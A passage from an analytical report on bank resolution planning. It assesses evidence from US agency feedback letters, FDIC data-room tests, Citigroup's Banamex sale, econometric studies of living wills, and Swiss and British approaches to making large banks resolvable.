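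The exercise tested the bank's forecasts and procedures better than it tested whether the bank could raise cash. Citigroup's options included selling assets faster, delaying less important payments and borrowing from the Federal Reserve's discount window. Only the delayed payments are mostly within the bank's control. Faster sales bring lower prices, especially if other banks are selling too. Banks can plan on the discount window for only a few days, and the Federal Reserve decides whether to lend.

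The agencies had asked Citigroup to explain what approvals it would need from the authorities in each country where it has significant operations, how and when it would seek them, and what obstacles it might face. Its 2025 plan set out timelines, obstacles and ways to reduce them. In their letter, the agencies credited the bank with "considerable effort" in its research and analysis, but they didn't report that any foreign authority had promised to cooperate.

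The clean results may mean that the banks improved or that the agencies became easier to satisfy. GAO's findings lend some support to the first explanation. It found that weaknesses had already declined over time, with most of them in the plans for 2013 to 2015, and officials told it that the plans had "matured". That decline began long before the agencies' current leaders took over.

The law-firm analysis gives reasons to take the second reading seriously too. It describes the 2026 letters as much less prescriptive than earlier ones, links them to a wider deregulatory trend and to staff shortages at the agencies, and notes that supervisors have become more willing to rely on banks' internal checks. But the Comptroller of the Currency abstained from the FDIC's vote on the letters because he thought they still asked for too much. The drop from four shortcomings to none in one round is therefore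 weaker evidence of progress than the longer decline before it.

More tests are due when the agencies review the banks' 2027 plans. If the agencies repeat the fast run then, with inputs the banks haven't seen, the results should help show how much of the improvement is real.

The agencies released another set of letters on 29 September 2026, covering plans that large banks filed in October 2025 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations*, 2026). The Federal Reserve's *Agency Feedback Letters for 2026* (2026) lists a single template letter for the firms in Categories II and III, the tiers just below the G-SIBs, so outsiders can learn little from it about any one bank's abilities.

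### Filling a data room in 48 hours

Data rooms are well suited to testing because examiners can set a deadline and check what arrives. In an October 2025 speech, the FDIC called them key to letting bidders investigate a failed bank and make competitive offers. It outlined a round of tests at the end of that year, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC updates IDI resolution planning for large banks* (2026). These tests are part of the bank-level plans.

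In *Oversight of Prudential Regulators*, FDIC chairman Travis Hill (2026) told Congress on 4 June 2026 that the FDIC had recently begun testing whether large banks could send accurate operational and financial data to its data room in time to be useful. He did not report how many banks had taken part, how long they took or whether any had failed.

Three weeks later, the FDIC proposed to end compulsory capability tests under the bank-level rule and replace them in part with a voluntary one (Sullivan & Cromwell, *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule*, 2026). A participating bank would have 48 hours to fill a data room with everything a bidder would need to make an informed offer. It would get at least four weeks' notice and repeat the test every three years. Its deposit insurance premium would fall by half a basis point, or 0.005% of the amount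 on which it pays, only if it supplied everything.

For a bank that pays premiums on $1 trillion, the discount would be worth

$1 trillion × 0.00005 = $50 million a year.

That seems enough to interest a large bank, and the all-or-nothing rule makes the test demanding. Forty-eight hours is realistic, since the FDIC has about that long to sell a failed bank over a weekend. The four weeks' notice is less realistic, because a bank could use that time to find missing contracts and correct its loan files, and then pass a test it would fail on a Friday evening with no warning. Because the test is voluntary, the banks least able to pass, which supervisors most need to know about, would also be the most likely to stay away.

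In August 2026, the Financial Services Forum asked the FDIC to let the eight G-SIBs skip the new test and receive the full discount based on their existing capabilities, unless the agencies have found a specific fault in their data rooms. It argues that under single point of entry the insured bank stays open, so a data room for selling the whole bank after an FDIC takeover would prepare for the wrong event. The G-SIBs instead organise their data rooms around the businesses they would sell.

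This argument has some force, but it assumes that single point of entry will work, and the FDIC needs its own data room mainly for cases in which it doesn't. The Forum also has an interest in the answer, and its letter includes no test results. The FDIC has said that it expects to test the G-SIBs' insured banks only through the holding-company plans, but the agencies' letters to Citigroup on its 2023 and 2025 plans don't mention a timed data-room exercise. The request for an exemption is less persuasive because a bank that can already fill a data room in two days could demonstrate this with a two-day test.

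### Citigroup's long exit from Banamex

Tests like these cover the preparation for a sale. The best recent example of the sale itself is Citigroup's exit from Banamex, the large Mexican bank it bought in 2001. In January 2022 Citigroup announced that it would leave consumer and small-business banking in Mexico. It looked for a buyer while preparing to sell Banamex shares to the public. In May 2023, after long talks with the mining and railway company Grupo México, it gave up on a single buyer and chose the share offering.

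Citigroup completed the legal separation of Banamex only in December 2024, almost three years after announcing that it would leave the business. In September 2025, three years and eight months after the announcement, it agreed to sell 25% of Banamex to a Mexican businessman, Fernando Chico Pardo, which left it with about three-quarters.

Separating the operations Citigroup was giving up from those it was keeping caused much of the delay. Citigroup wanted to keep its business with large companies and institutions in Mexico, but that business was part of the same banking group. It had to divide the group into two, each with its own licences, staff, systems and contracts, and get regulators' approval. Politics made it harder to find a buyer. Mexico's president at the time, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, said publicly that he wanted Banamex to go to Mexican owners and that the buyer should avoid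 mass layoffs.

A failing bank would behave differently from Citigroup, which was solvent and could take its time to get a better price. Citigroup might also have finished sooner if it had been willing to sell everything it owned in Mexico, since a buyer could then have taken over the existing companies whole. But it had advantages that a failing bank would lack. Its staff had less reason to leave, its suppliers were not worried about payment, and its managers were not trying to sell several other businesses under a bankruptcy judge's supervision.

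Plans with short timetables may underestimate how long a sale takes. Goldman Sachs forecasts its capital and cash over 18 months of resolution, but the legal separation of Banamex alone took almost twice as long. Delay also costs money if the business is losing clients. Suppose a unit uses up $200 million a month and would sell for $5 billion. It would need $1.2 billion of support if the sale took six months, but $7 billion, more than its sale price, if the sale took 35 months.

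Plans should therefore count on quick sales mainly for businesses that already have their own companies, licences and systems. Other businesses need to be separated before a crisis, because separation is slow. Banamex is now much closer to having all three than it was in 2021, whatever Citigroup's motives were. In their 2024 letter, the agencies called the bank's efforts to simplify its structure "consistent with improving the resolvability" of the group. They also praised its process for evaluating separability options when the Mexican separation was in its third year, so a good process for choosing what to sell evidently does not ensure a quick sale.

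### One failure or many

All the tests above deal with one bank at a time. In 2018 GAO asked experts about the strategies in the G-SIBs' 2017 plans. Most thought a G-SIB could probably carry out single point of entry if its failure affected only itself, but most thought success was unlikely during a widespread market disruption, according to regreport.info's *Report offers mixed views on effectiveness of GSIB bankruptcy strategies*.

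Businesses would be harder to sell if several banks were in trouble at once. Healthy rivals may be glad to buy one failed bank's custody or wealth management business, but if three banks are in trouble, three similar businesses are for sale and some of the buyers in each plan are now sellers. Other dealers become less willing to take over derivatives for the same reason. A data room that a bank can fill in 48 hours would still help, but only if someone has the money to bid and is willing to take the risk.

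The experts were judging the 2017 plans, which came before the fast runs and the assurance frameworks. Most rated the banks' measures against financial obstacles as potentially somewhat effective, and some worried that it would be hard to forecast what subsidiaries would need. Work on derivatives models since 2023 addresses part of that worry, but it doesn't help with the shortage of buyers and cash in a general crisis, which no bank can fix by improving its own systems.

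Some of the experts' suggestions were therefore for the government. They included giving a failed bank's subsidiaries access to public liquidity, to reassure their clients and lenders, and keeping the Orderly Liquidation Authority in case bankruptcy proved unworkable. A few experts objected to offering public liquidity because banks and their lenders might take more risk if they expected it.

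## How to separate the effect of planning from other causes

Resolution planning was only one of several reasons for the largest American banks to change after 2012. Regulators were also raising capital requirements, introducing liquidity rules and limiting what parent companies could owe. Some banks were still reorganizing the companies they had bought during the financial crisis. Planning contributed to a change only if the change would have been smaller or come later without it.

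### What else could explain each change

| Rival cause | Whom it affected | What it could explain | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital surcharge for G-SIBs (2015) | The eight American G-SIBs | Fewer derivatives and hard-to-value assets | Fewer legal entities |
| Liquidity coverage ratio (from 2015) | Large banks | More liquid assets in the group | Which subsidiaries hold them |
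| TLAC rule (2017) | The eight G-SIBs and the American arms of foreign ones | Clean holding companies and more long-term debt | Support agreements |
| Intermediate holding company rule (2014) | Foreign banks with large American subsidiaries | A single parent for those subsidiaries | Anything at the American G-SIBs |
| Tidying up after mergers | Banks that had bought rivals | Fewer legal entities | Liquidity and contracts |
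| Cost cutting | All banks | Fewer legal entities, sales of businesses, shared service companies | Cash set aside for a crisis, which reduces income |

The surcharge raises a bank's capital requirement according to a score based partly on complexity. The Federal Reserve calculates the complexity part from the bank's derivatives, securities and hard-to-value assets. A bank can therefore lower its score by selling a complicated trading portfolio, but not by closing dormant companies.

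Correa and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Bank Complexity, Governance, and Risk* that liquidity rules might have indirectly reduced the number of subsidiaries in a banking group. A group with many subsidiaries can move spare cash to whichever one is short. If the rules make the group hold more liquid assets anyway, that advantage is worth less, so the group has less reason to be complex. They think capital rules could either increase or reduce complexity.

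Foreign banks need separate treatment because another rule also made some of them restructure. In 2014 the Federal Reserve required those with at least $50 billion of assets in American subsidiaries to put nearly all of these subsidiaries under one American holding company by July 2016. A foreign bank that owned its American bank and its American broker-dealer through separate chains of companies had to bring both under the new holding company, whatever its resolution plan proposed. GAO counted 46 shortcomings in the plans that foreign G-SIBs filed in 2013 and 2014, and six in those from 2017 and 2018. The July 2016 deadline fell between the two rounds, so the new holding companies may have removed some of the shortcomings.

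Mergers and cost cutting are harder to date. Each company in a group needs accounts, tax returns and directors, so a bank under pressure to save money has reason to close the ones it doesn't use. In January 2009, three and a half years before it filed its first plan, Citigroup set up a division called Citi Holdings to get rid of businesses it no longer wanted. That effort probably caused some of the sharp fall in the number of its subsidiaries during 2012 and 2013.

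A few of the claimed changes have no obvious cause other than planning. No other American rule required secured support agreements, draft bankruptcy papers or estimates of the cash each subsidiary would need after the parent failed, and a bank trying to save money would not have produced them. We can attribute these changes mostly to planning without any statistics. It is harder to isolate planning's effect on the number of legal entities, because almost everything else happening to large banks could have reduced it too.

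### How difference-in-differences works

Researchers often deal with overlapping causes by comparing two groups over time, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that large banks have to file plans and small ones don't, and that the average bank in each group has this many companies:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks that must file | 400 | 300 | −25% |
| Banks that need not file | 50 | 45 | −10% |

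The small banks closed 10% of their companies without having to plan for anything. If the large banks had done the same, they would have ended up with 360. They have 300, so the method credits planning with 60 of the 100 closures. Researchers usually make the comparison in logarithms, which turn percentage changes into simple differences:

ln(300/400) − ln(45/50) ≈ −0.288 + 0.105 ≈ −0.18.

A result of −0.18 means about 17% fewer companies than expected, which is the gap between 360 and 300.

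This method works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the planning requirement. Large banks that had just completed big mergers might have closed 20% of their companies anyway, in which case planning accounts for only 20 closures. The method also fails if something else affected only the large banks at the same time. If a new capital rule only for large banks led them to close 40 companies, for example, the calculation would still attribute 60 closures to planning, although planning caused only 20.

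### What Correa and Goldberg found

Correa and Goldberg applied this method to American-owned bank holding companies with at least $25 billion in assets, at 2012 prices. Their regression on legal entities uses quarterly data on 47 of these companies from the second quarter of 2009 to the second quarter of 2018. The sample includes Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which Goldberg and Meehl left out of their count. It excludes foreign-owned groups, so the intermediate holding company rule can't explain the results.

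The planning requirement started at different times for different banks. Correa and Goldberg date it from July 2012 for those with more than $250 billion in assets, July 2013 for those above $100 billion and the end of 2013 for those above $50 billion. Banks between $25 billion and $50 billion never had to file, so they serve as the comparison throughout. In simplified form, the equation is

log(number of entities) = bank's own level + β × (1 if it must file, otherwise 0) + controls.

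The controls include the bank's size and the make-up of its balance sheet, along with economic growth, the amount of credit in the economy and expected stock market volatility. The coefficient β is the estimated effect of having to file. Correa and Goldberg also ran versions in which the effect could differ for banks that had more than $750 billion in assets in 2009. Their July 2020 working paper gives these estimates ("n.s." marks those that were not statistically significant even at the 10% level):

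| Outcome | All banks | Banks up to $750 billion | Extra effect above $750 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of legal entities | −0.160 | −0.115 | −0.230 |
| Range of businesses | −0.053 (n.s.) | −0.083 (n.s.) | 0.048 (n.s.) |
| Geographic range | −0.070 (n.s.) | −0.088 (n.s.) | 0.082 (n.s.) |
| Systemic risk | −4.404 | 0.507 (n.s.) | −21.333 |
| Liquidity risk | 0.051 | 0.058 | −0.028 |

On average, banks that had to file ended up with about 15% fewer companies than they otherwise would have had, with a margin of error from roughly 6% to 23%. For banks up to $750 billion, the estimate is 11% and only weakly significant. For the handful of banks above that size, the two effects add up to −0.345, or about 29% fewer, so a bank that would have had 2,000 companies would have about 1,400.

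The range of businesses and the geographic range are indexes that combine several measures, such as the number of industries and countries in which a group has companies. Neither changed significantly, so even if planning led banks to close companies, there is no sign that it led them to leave businesses or countries. Correa and Goldberg had also expected better-governed banks to close fewer companies, on the theory that these banks' complexity served a purpose, but found no such difference.

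The result for systemic risk needs more caution. The measure, SRISK, estimates how much capital a bank would be short of after a severe fall in the stock market. It fell by about 21 (apparently billions of dollars) at the largest banks and hardly changed at others. But more capital lowers a bank's SRISK whatever its structure. The largest banks were adding capital during these years because other rules required it, so the finding would look much the same if living wills had had no effect.

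Correa and Goldberg found the opposite for liquidity risk, which they measure by how a bank's share price responds when short-term borrowing between banks becomes more expensive. This measure rose by 0.051, about half a standard deviation, which they interpret as greater exposure. The rise was smaller at the largest banks. They suggest a trade-off, since a group with fewer companies may have fewer ways to share cash internally. But their measure reflects investors' view of the whole group, so it can't show whether the subsidiaries held more cash of their own.

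In their October 2020 revision, Correa and Goldberg again report fewer entities, lower systemic risk on average and higher liquidity risk. They add that systemic risk may have risen at the least complex banks and fell most clearly at complex banks with better governance. The *Journal of Banking & Finance* published the paper in 2022.

### Why the effect of planning may be smaller

Correa and Goldberg checked their result with a placebo test, which looks for an effect at a time when there shouldn't be one. Using only data from 2009 to 2012, they pretended the requirement had begun when Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, and found no significant change in complexity. They report that banks with and without the requirement had generally moved in parallel beforehand. These checks make it less likely that the large banks were simply continuing an earlier decline.

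The placebo test can't rule out causes that arrived after 2012, and a three-year window may be too short to detect a gradual one. Correa and Goldberg note that new capital and liquidity rules took effect in the same years and say that the role of living wills in changing risk is "difficult to isolate". They attribute the general fall they found in bank-specific risk mainly to other regulations. If planning had caused that fall by simplifying the groups, risk should have fallen most at the most complex banks, and it didn't.

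The comparison group is also weak for the largest banks, which matter most. Every bank above $50 billion had to file a living will, so no exempt bank is close to JPMorgan's size. Researchers have to estimate the effect on the largest banks by comparing them with their own past and with far smaller banks. In *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"* (Cetorelli and Traina, 2021), a study of living wills and banks' funding costs, the ten smallest banks subject to the requirement had about $90 billion in assets on average, and the ten largest exempt banks had about $30 billion. Cetorelli and Traina chose a different method partly because of this gap.

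Another weakness is that the equation doesn't remove changes common to all banks in a given quarter, as a standard version of the method would. Correa and Goldberg instead control for three general measures (growth, credit and market volatility). If banks of every size were closing companies for a reason these measures don't reflect, such as cheaper software for combining their accounts, the estimated effect of living wills could include part of that common decline.

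Planning may still have had an effect despite these objections. The estimated effect is concentrated among the largest banks, which fits the agencies' aims and Goldberg and Meehl's finding that the net decline came from the very top of the list. But the same few banks faced the heaviest demands under nearly every new rule, so it seems safer to treat 29% as the combined effect of several pressures, including planning.

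### The criteria came four years after the assumed start

The dates offer another way to test the result. Correa and Goldberg measure the effect of planning from July 2012. They attribute the fall in the number of companies partly to the agencies' guidance on legal entities, but the agencies did not issue the detailed criteria until April 2016.

For the largest banks, the period after July 2012 contains 24 quarters, and only the last eight full quarters follow the criteria. Suppose the criteria had caused the entire effect. To produce an average of −0.345 over all 24 quarters, the effect during the last eight would have had to be roughly

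−0.345 × 24 ÷ 8 ≈ −1.04,

which means about 64% fewer companies. A fall that steep within two years is hard to believe, so a good part of the decline probably came before the criteria.

GAO's breakdown of the agencies' findings supports the same conclusion. The agencies told banks in August 2014 to simplify their structures, but they recorded no formal weaknesses concerning legal entities in the eight American G-SIBs' 2013 and 2014 plans. They recorded five in the 2015 plans and three in the 2017 plans.

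An early decline in the number of companies could still be an effect of planning. To write its first plan, a bank had to find out what each of its companies did, and some must have turned out to do nothing. Banks may also have guessed what the agencies would ask for later. But eliminating companies left over from mergers could also cause an early decline. JPMorgan's total in the Federal Reserve's database, for example, had been falling since 2008.

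Researchers could separate these explanations better by estimating the effect for each year instead of one average for the whole period. Sharp drops after August 2014 and April 2016 would suggest that the agencies' demands mattered. A drop in late 2012 would fit the idea that writing the plans exposed useless companies. A steady decline through all these dates would point to mergers and cost cutting.

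### Balance sheets became simpler before the new rules

Banks had also begun to simplify their balance sheets well before they filed any plans. *The Simplification of Banking Organizations' Balance Sheets After the Financial Crisis* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, April 2026), by the law professor Ilya Beylin, examines the "Level 3" assets of six of the eight American G-SIBs, leaving out Bank of New York Mellon and State Street. The value of these assets depends heavily on inputs that can't be observed in a market, so banks have to estimate it. Doubts about such estimates made the 2008 crisis worse.

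Between 2007 and 2024, Level 3 assets as a share of all the assets that banks regularly revalue fell to about an eighth of the earlier figure. Growth in the total would have reduced the share by itself, but the amount of Level 3 assets also fell. Complex derivatives declined more slowly than other Level 3 assets, so they now make up a larger part of the category.

Much of the fall in Level 3 assets came before the end of 2012, and Beylin could find no relevant change under the Dodd-Frank Act that took effect before then. Banks filed the first living wills in July 2012, but these can't explain a decline that was already under way in earlier years.

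Beylin offers several explanations for the early fall. From about 2008, supervisors may have used their existing powers to press banks to simplify. Executives who had just been through the crisis may have become less willing to hold assets they couldn't value, and some banks sold stakes in hedge funds before any rule required it. Markets for some complicated products, such as certain asset-backed securities, had also shrunk. Part of the fall may be only an accounting change, because a bank can move an asset out of Level 3 when better price data becomes available, without selling it.

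Beylin's findings don't contradict Correa and Goldberg's, because he measured assets, and a bank can sell complicated assets without closing any subsidiaries. He had no comparison group either. His evidence still makes it risky to compare a bank in 2007 with the same bank in 2017 and credit the difference to living wills, because banks and their supervisors were already simplifying when the new laws arrived.

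He also shows how the details of a rule can help identify its effect. The G-SIB surcharge depends partly on a bank's Level 3 assets but not on its Level 3 liabilities. The assets fell further than the liabilities, as one would expect if banks were trying to reduce their surcharge. A similar test for resolution planning would look for changes that banks had no reason to make except resolution planning.

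### What investors believed

Living wills may also have changed what investors expected the government to do. Investors accept a lower return from a bank they think is too big to fail because they expect a rescue. A believable plan for letting the bank fail should make them ask for a higher return.

Cetorelli and Traina tested this with a method called synthetic control. For each bank subject to the requirement, they constructed a weighted mix of exempt banks that resembled it before the policy, then compared the two afterwards. Suppose the cost of capital was 2.5% a year for both the bank and the mix before the policy, and later fell to 2.3% for the bank and 2.1% for the mix. The estimated effect would be an increase of 0.2 percentage points, even though the bank's own cost fell.

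They found that living wills raised a bank's cost of capital by 22 basis points a year, or 0.22 percentage points. This is about a tenth of total funding costs. A bank with $500 billion of funding would pay

$500 billion × 0.0022 = $1.1 billion

more each year. The effect was stronger at banks that already looked systemically important. When Cetorelli and Traina applied their estimate for each bank to the amount of its funding, the total came to $42 billion a year. They interpret this as a reduction in the subsidy that banks had enjoyed because investors expected rescues. On that reading, the banks' loss is mostly a gain for the taxpayers who had been carrying the risk.

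Most of the increase was in the cost of equity. The cost of debt other than deposits rose by roughly 10 to 20 basis points, while the effect on deposits was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Cetorelli and Traina treat deposits as a placebo, since insured depositors get their money back with or without a rescue and have little reason to react. In a separate check, they compared about 22,000 bond issues by affected banks with about 116,000 by other American financial firms from 2009 to 2016. Borrowing costs relative to Treasury bonds fell for both groups, but by about 20 basis points less at the affected banks.

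The deposit test helps to rule out a general rise in banks' funding costs. It is less useful for ruling out the effects of other reforms, because any law that made rescues of large banks less likely would also have affected shareholders and bondholders but not insured depositors. The Dodd-Frank Act contained several such measures, including the Orderly Liquidation Authority. Cetorelli and Traina also cite research showing that the price of insuring large banks' debt against default rose after Lehman's failure, an increase the researchers linked to weaker expectations of a rescue. So investors may have started to expect fewer rescues before anyone proposed a living will.

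Even if living wills caused the whole 22-basis-point effect, it would measure only what investors believed. The effect in the bond comparison began when the government announced the policy, before any bank had filed a plan or moved any cash. Investors may have reacted to a signal that the government meant to let banks fail. Their reaction is not evidence that JPMorgan or Citigroup had become easier to wind down, though a smaller subsidy would have given both banks less reason to stay large and complicated.

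### Whether banks changed when the agencies pushed

If planning caused the changes, banks should have changed more when the agencies pressed them harder. The record of findings allows a rough test. GAO counted the weaknesses in the eight American G-SIBs' plans up to 2023, and the last row comes from the agencies' 2026 letters.

| Plans filed | Type of plan | Shortcomings | Deficiencies |
|---|---|---|---|
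| 2013–14 | Full | 58 | 0 |
| 2015 | Full | 25 | 18 |
| 2017 | Full | 4 | 0 |
| 2019 | Full | 6 | 0 |
| 2021 | Targeted | 1 | 0 |
| 2023 | Full | 4 | 0 |
| 2025 | Targeted | 0 | 0 |

Regulators put pressure on the banks in two rounds, but only the second carried a threat of sanctions. In August 2014 the FDIC declared the plans of eleven large American and foreign banks not credible. The Federal Reserve demanded improvements but did not join that finding, so the banks faced no statutory penalty. The total number of weaknesses in the plans of the eight American G-SIBs then fell by about a quarter, from 58 to 43. In April 2016 the two agencies jointly rejected five plans and set a deadline for fixing them, with sanctions for any bank that missed it. The next plans had four weaknesses.

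The contrast suggests that banks respond much more to a joint rejection than to criticism alone. But the first comparison is shaky, because the agencies did not label individual findings in their letters on the 2013 and 2014 plans, so GAO had to decide which criticisms counted as shortcomings. In 2016 the agencies also published detailed guidance on what they wanted. Some banks may have improved because the requirements were clearer, and the threat of sanctions may have mattered less than the figures suggest.

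Wells Fargo offers a cleaner comparison because all eight G-SIBs faced much the same capital, liquidity and debt rules in late 2016, but only Wells Fargo was under sanctions for its plan. It satisfied the agencies about four months later. The other four banks with rejected plans had fixed them without being sanctioned. GAO doesn't name the banks, but it found that only two deficiencies missed the agencies' deadline and that the bank concerned later fixed both, which fits Wells Fargo's case.

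None of the rival causes explains why one bank corrected these particular faults in those months. The only complication is that a scandal broke in September 2016 over accounts that Wells Fargo's staff had opened without customers' permission, which gave the bank's managers another reason to placate regulators. The bank's corrections are good evidence that sanctions made it fix its plan, but weaker evidence of structural change, because part of the fault lay in its written criteria for its legal entities, which a bank can rewrite without closing a company.

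The capital findings are a reason not to read too much into the totals. The agencies found one capital weakness across the eight banks in the 2013–14 round, one in the 2015 plans and none since. Federal Reserve officials give the TLAC rule some of the credit for easing capital problems, but a fall from one to zero is weak evidence about the effect of either the rule or the plans. The liquidity findings are more informative, with 16 weaknesses in the first round, ten in the 2015 plans and none in those from 2017 to 2021. The liquidity coverage ratio might explain some of this fall, but it applies to the group as a whole, while the 2016 guidance dealt with the needs of each subsidiary.

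### Why fewer findings could mean a lighter review

Findings can fall because banks improved, because the agencies looked less closely, or both. The number also depends on the kind of plan. The two lowest totals, one in 2021 and zero in 2025, come from targeted plans, which cover less than full plans. Among full plans, the totals since 2017 are four, six and four. Most of the drop since 2013 came between the 2015 and 2017 plans, with no clear trend since.

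Agency officials told GAO that they generally assess the main areas regularly but test only some of them in each review, so an area may have no findings because nobody tested it that year. The largest banks also now file a full plan only once every four years, which gives examiners fewer chances to review a whole plan and find problems.

The voting rules also lower the count. The agencies record the milder grade when they disagree about whether a problem is a deficiency. If they disagree about whether it is even a shortcoming, they make no formal finding and only describe the problem in the letter. GAO found one such case. Either agency can therefore keep a problem out of the totals by itself. GAO also reports that senior staff and board members rely largely on professional judgement when they grade a weakness, so new leadership at one agency could reduce the number of findings even if the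 banks did not change.

Banks have also learned what the agencies want to read. After more than a decade of guidance and feedback letters, a competent team can write a plan that avoids every criticism the agencies have made before. This has some value, because some of those criticisms concerned real obstacles. But it also means the agencies will find few faults unless they keep asking for things the banks haven't prepared.

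Regulators' expectations have risen to some extent, most clearly in the derivatives tests behind all four shortcomings in the 2023 plans. A bank that failed such a test may still have been much better prepared than one whose models drew no criticism in 2017, when nobody had asked it to run them that way.

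## How Swiss and British requirements changed their banks

American banks faced so many new rules at once that the effect of resolution planning is hard to isolate. Switzerland and the United Kingdom prepared for the failure of large banks in other ways, and comparing the results helps show which kinds of pressure change a bank's structure. Switzerland required its two largest banks to protect their domestic business and offered them lower capital requirements if they went further. The United Kingdom made banks publish assessments of their own readiness for resolution and, under a separate law, ordered the largest ones to put retail banking in its own company.

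### The Swiss emergency plan

An American bank writes its own resolution plan, but in Switzerland the financial supervisor, FINMA, writes the plan for restructuring or liquidating a global banking group. The bank writes a recovery plan and an emergency plan. The recovery plan sets out how the bank would stabilise itself in a crisis without government help (FINMA, 2020). The emergency plan shows how it would keep providing the services on which the Swiss economy depends, mainly domestic deposits, lending and payments.

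The emergency plan is a last resort if the bank can't recover and FINMA can't restructure the group. The Swiss business would then carry on while other companies in the group went bankrupt. For that to work, it has to be in a company that has its own licence, capital and cash and isn't liable for the rest of the group's debts. Swiss law gave UBS and Credit Suisse until the end of 2019 to show they could do this, but let them decide how.

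### What UBS and Credit Suisse built

UBS had to change the most at the top of the group. Its parent company, UBS AG, was a large bank, so its bankruptcy would have stopped a great deal of banking business. In 2014 UBS set up a holding company, UBS Group AG, which offered shareholders one of its own shares for each share in UBS AG. The exchange took place that November and December, according to UBS's *Corporate Actions*. Investors now owned the holding company, which owned the bank and could issue debt to absorb the bank's losses.

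In June 2015 a new subsidiary with its own banking licence, UBS Switzerland AG, took over the retail, corporate and wealth management business that UBS AG had booked in Switzerland. UBS (2015) described the transfer as a step towards better resolvability. Credit Suisse, which already had a holding company, moved its Swiss business into a separate bank, Credit Suisse (Schweiz) AG, in November 2016. Both groups also put shared staff and systems into service companies for operational continuity.

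FINMA considered the requirements for structural separation met by the end of 2019. Its *Focus on the large global Swiss banks*, a review of progress in 2020, attributes this mainly to the holding companies and the transfers to Swiss subsidiaries.

UBS had not fully separated its companies. When FINMA approved the bank's emergency plan in early 2020, it said that certain "joint and several liabilities", for which a creditor can demand the whole debt from either of two companies, were still too large. If UBS Switzerland had to pay debts that UBS AG could not, UBS AG's failure might have brought down UBS Switzerland too. A year later, UBS was still reducing some of its internal financial ties on a schedule agreed with FINMA, according to FINMA's *Resolution report 2021* (2021).

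### What the capital rebates were worth

The Swiss reward was a discount on required "gone-concern" capital, which is mostly long-term debt and serves the same purpose as the debt required by the American TLAC rule. From 2016 to 2022, FINMA decided each year how much of the maximum discount each bank had earned. FINMA's *Assessment process for UBS's resolvability* explains that only measures beyond the legal minimum counted. The discount lowered the requirements for the group and its parent company but not for the Swiss subsidiary.

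In October 2015 UBS (2015) put the maximum at 2% of its total exposure, a broad measure that ignores risk, or 5.7% of its risk-weighted assets. Four years later Credit Suisse had earned 40% of its maximum and UBS 42.5%. For a bank with an exposure of 1 trillion Swiss francs, 42.5% of the maximum would be

1 trillion × 0.02 × 0.425 = 8.5 billion francs

less loss-absorbing debt. If that debt costs one percentage point more than the funding it replaces, the bank saves 85 million francs a year. The full rebate would save it 200 million. That is worth some effort, but it probably wouldn't persuade a bank to give up a profitable business.

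A bank that FINMA considers easier to resolve may hold less of the debt that would absorb losses in a resolution. So if FINMA is too optimistic about a bank, the bank enters a crisis with an unreliable plan and less of that debt.

### Whether the reward caused the restructuring

In the prospectus for the share exchange, UBS (2014) described the new structure as a response to "too-big-to-fail" requirements. One reason it gave was an expected rebate that would lower the group's overall capital requirement. It also said the changes would not affect its strategy or how it served clients. This resembles what Correa and Goldberg found in the United States, where the number of companies fell but the range of businesses did not change significantly.

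The timing makes the rebate look less important. UBS had created its holding company and its Swiss bank before FINMA assessed the group for a rebate. Even in October 2015, UBS said that the size of its rebate was "still not clear". It may have acted in the hope of a rebate, but it could not have known how large the rebate would be. It did know that the law required a workable emergency plan.

A bank's stated reasons can also make a compulsory change look voluntary. UBS's 2014 programme included an American intermediate holding company, due by mid-2016. UBS presented this company, along with the Swiss changes, as a way to improve resolvability, but the Federal Reserve's rule for foreign banks would have forced UBS to create it anyway. Credit Suisse had both a regulatory and a commercial motive for its separate Swiss bank, since it planned to raise capital by selling a minority of the shares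 to the public. It dropped the sale in 2017 but kept the bank.

The rebates more plausibly explain later improvements in the banks' capabilities. By the end of 2019 FINMA was satisfied with the banks' structures, yet each bank had earned less than half of its maximum rebate. Both had reached the maximum available by the time the scheme ended. Between those dates, according to FINMA, they became better at valuing their assets in a crisis, updating their estimates of capital and liquidity, and keeping their access to payment and settlement systems. The rebates were meant to encourage this kind of improvement beyond the legal minimum.

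Three smaller Swiss banks, Raiffeisen, Zürcher Kantonalbank and PostFinance, had to write emergency plans but could not earn rebates. None had an effective plan at the end of 2019. FINMA's *Recovery and resolution*, which covers 2025, reports that the plans Raiffeisen and Zürcher Kantonalbank submitted at the end of 2024 met the requirements, while PostFinance still lacked enough loss-absorbing funds. These banks had little foreign business to separate, so they are a poor test of whether rebates change a bank's structure, but they show that a bank can take years to meet a legal requirement when the remaining obstacle is money.

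### A plan that met the rules but could not be used

In March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse instead of using FINMA's resolution plan or the bank's emergency plan. *Deep Dive Parent Bank Resolution Planning* (2025), an analysis by the Swiss law firm Homburger, points to a weakness in the emergency plan's design. The essential Swiss services were in their own subsidiary, but activating the plan would probably have bankrupted the parent bank. The parent's trading partners around the world would not have been safe, even if Swiss depositors were.

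FINMA rated the emergency plans of both big banks as effective and ready to implement, but it has since changed its mind about such plans. Its *UBS resolution report* (2025) found that UBS's plan largely complied with the law but "cannot be regarded as executable". According to FINMA, the Credit Suisse crisis had shown that a global bank's emergency plan could not keep Swiss services going and protect international financial stability at the same time.

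UBS had done most of what the law required and had actually set up a separate Swiss bank. But lawmakers had aimed the requirement at domestic services, so it did much less for the rest of the group. Even when a bank makes the structural change an authority requires, the authority may find that it should have required a different one.

In November 2026 FINMA reported that UBS had made substantial progress in fitting the emergency plan into a wider plan for selling or closing the group in stages. It also approved UBS's recovery plan, in which the bank now makes more cautious assumptions about how much it could raise by selling assets (AWP's *Finma genehmigt Stabilisierungsplan der UBS* (2026)). FINMA still prefers single point of entry and considers it feasible, but says it would also need extensive liquidity support from the state, which UBS cannot replace by reorganising its companies.

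### How Britain makes banks assess themselves

In Britain the Bank of England would carry out the resolution itself, without needing a bankruptcy judge's permission. For the largest banks it plans to use "bail-in", which means writing down the parent's debt or converting it into shares so that investors recapitalise the group. Six of the eight largest British banks have a single-point-of-entry strategy. HSBC and Santander UK have multiple points of entry, because authorities in several countries would each resolve part of the group.

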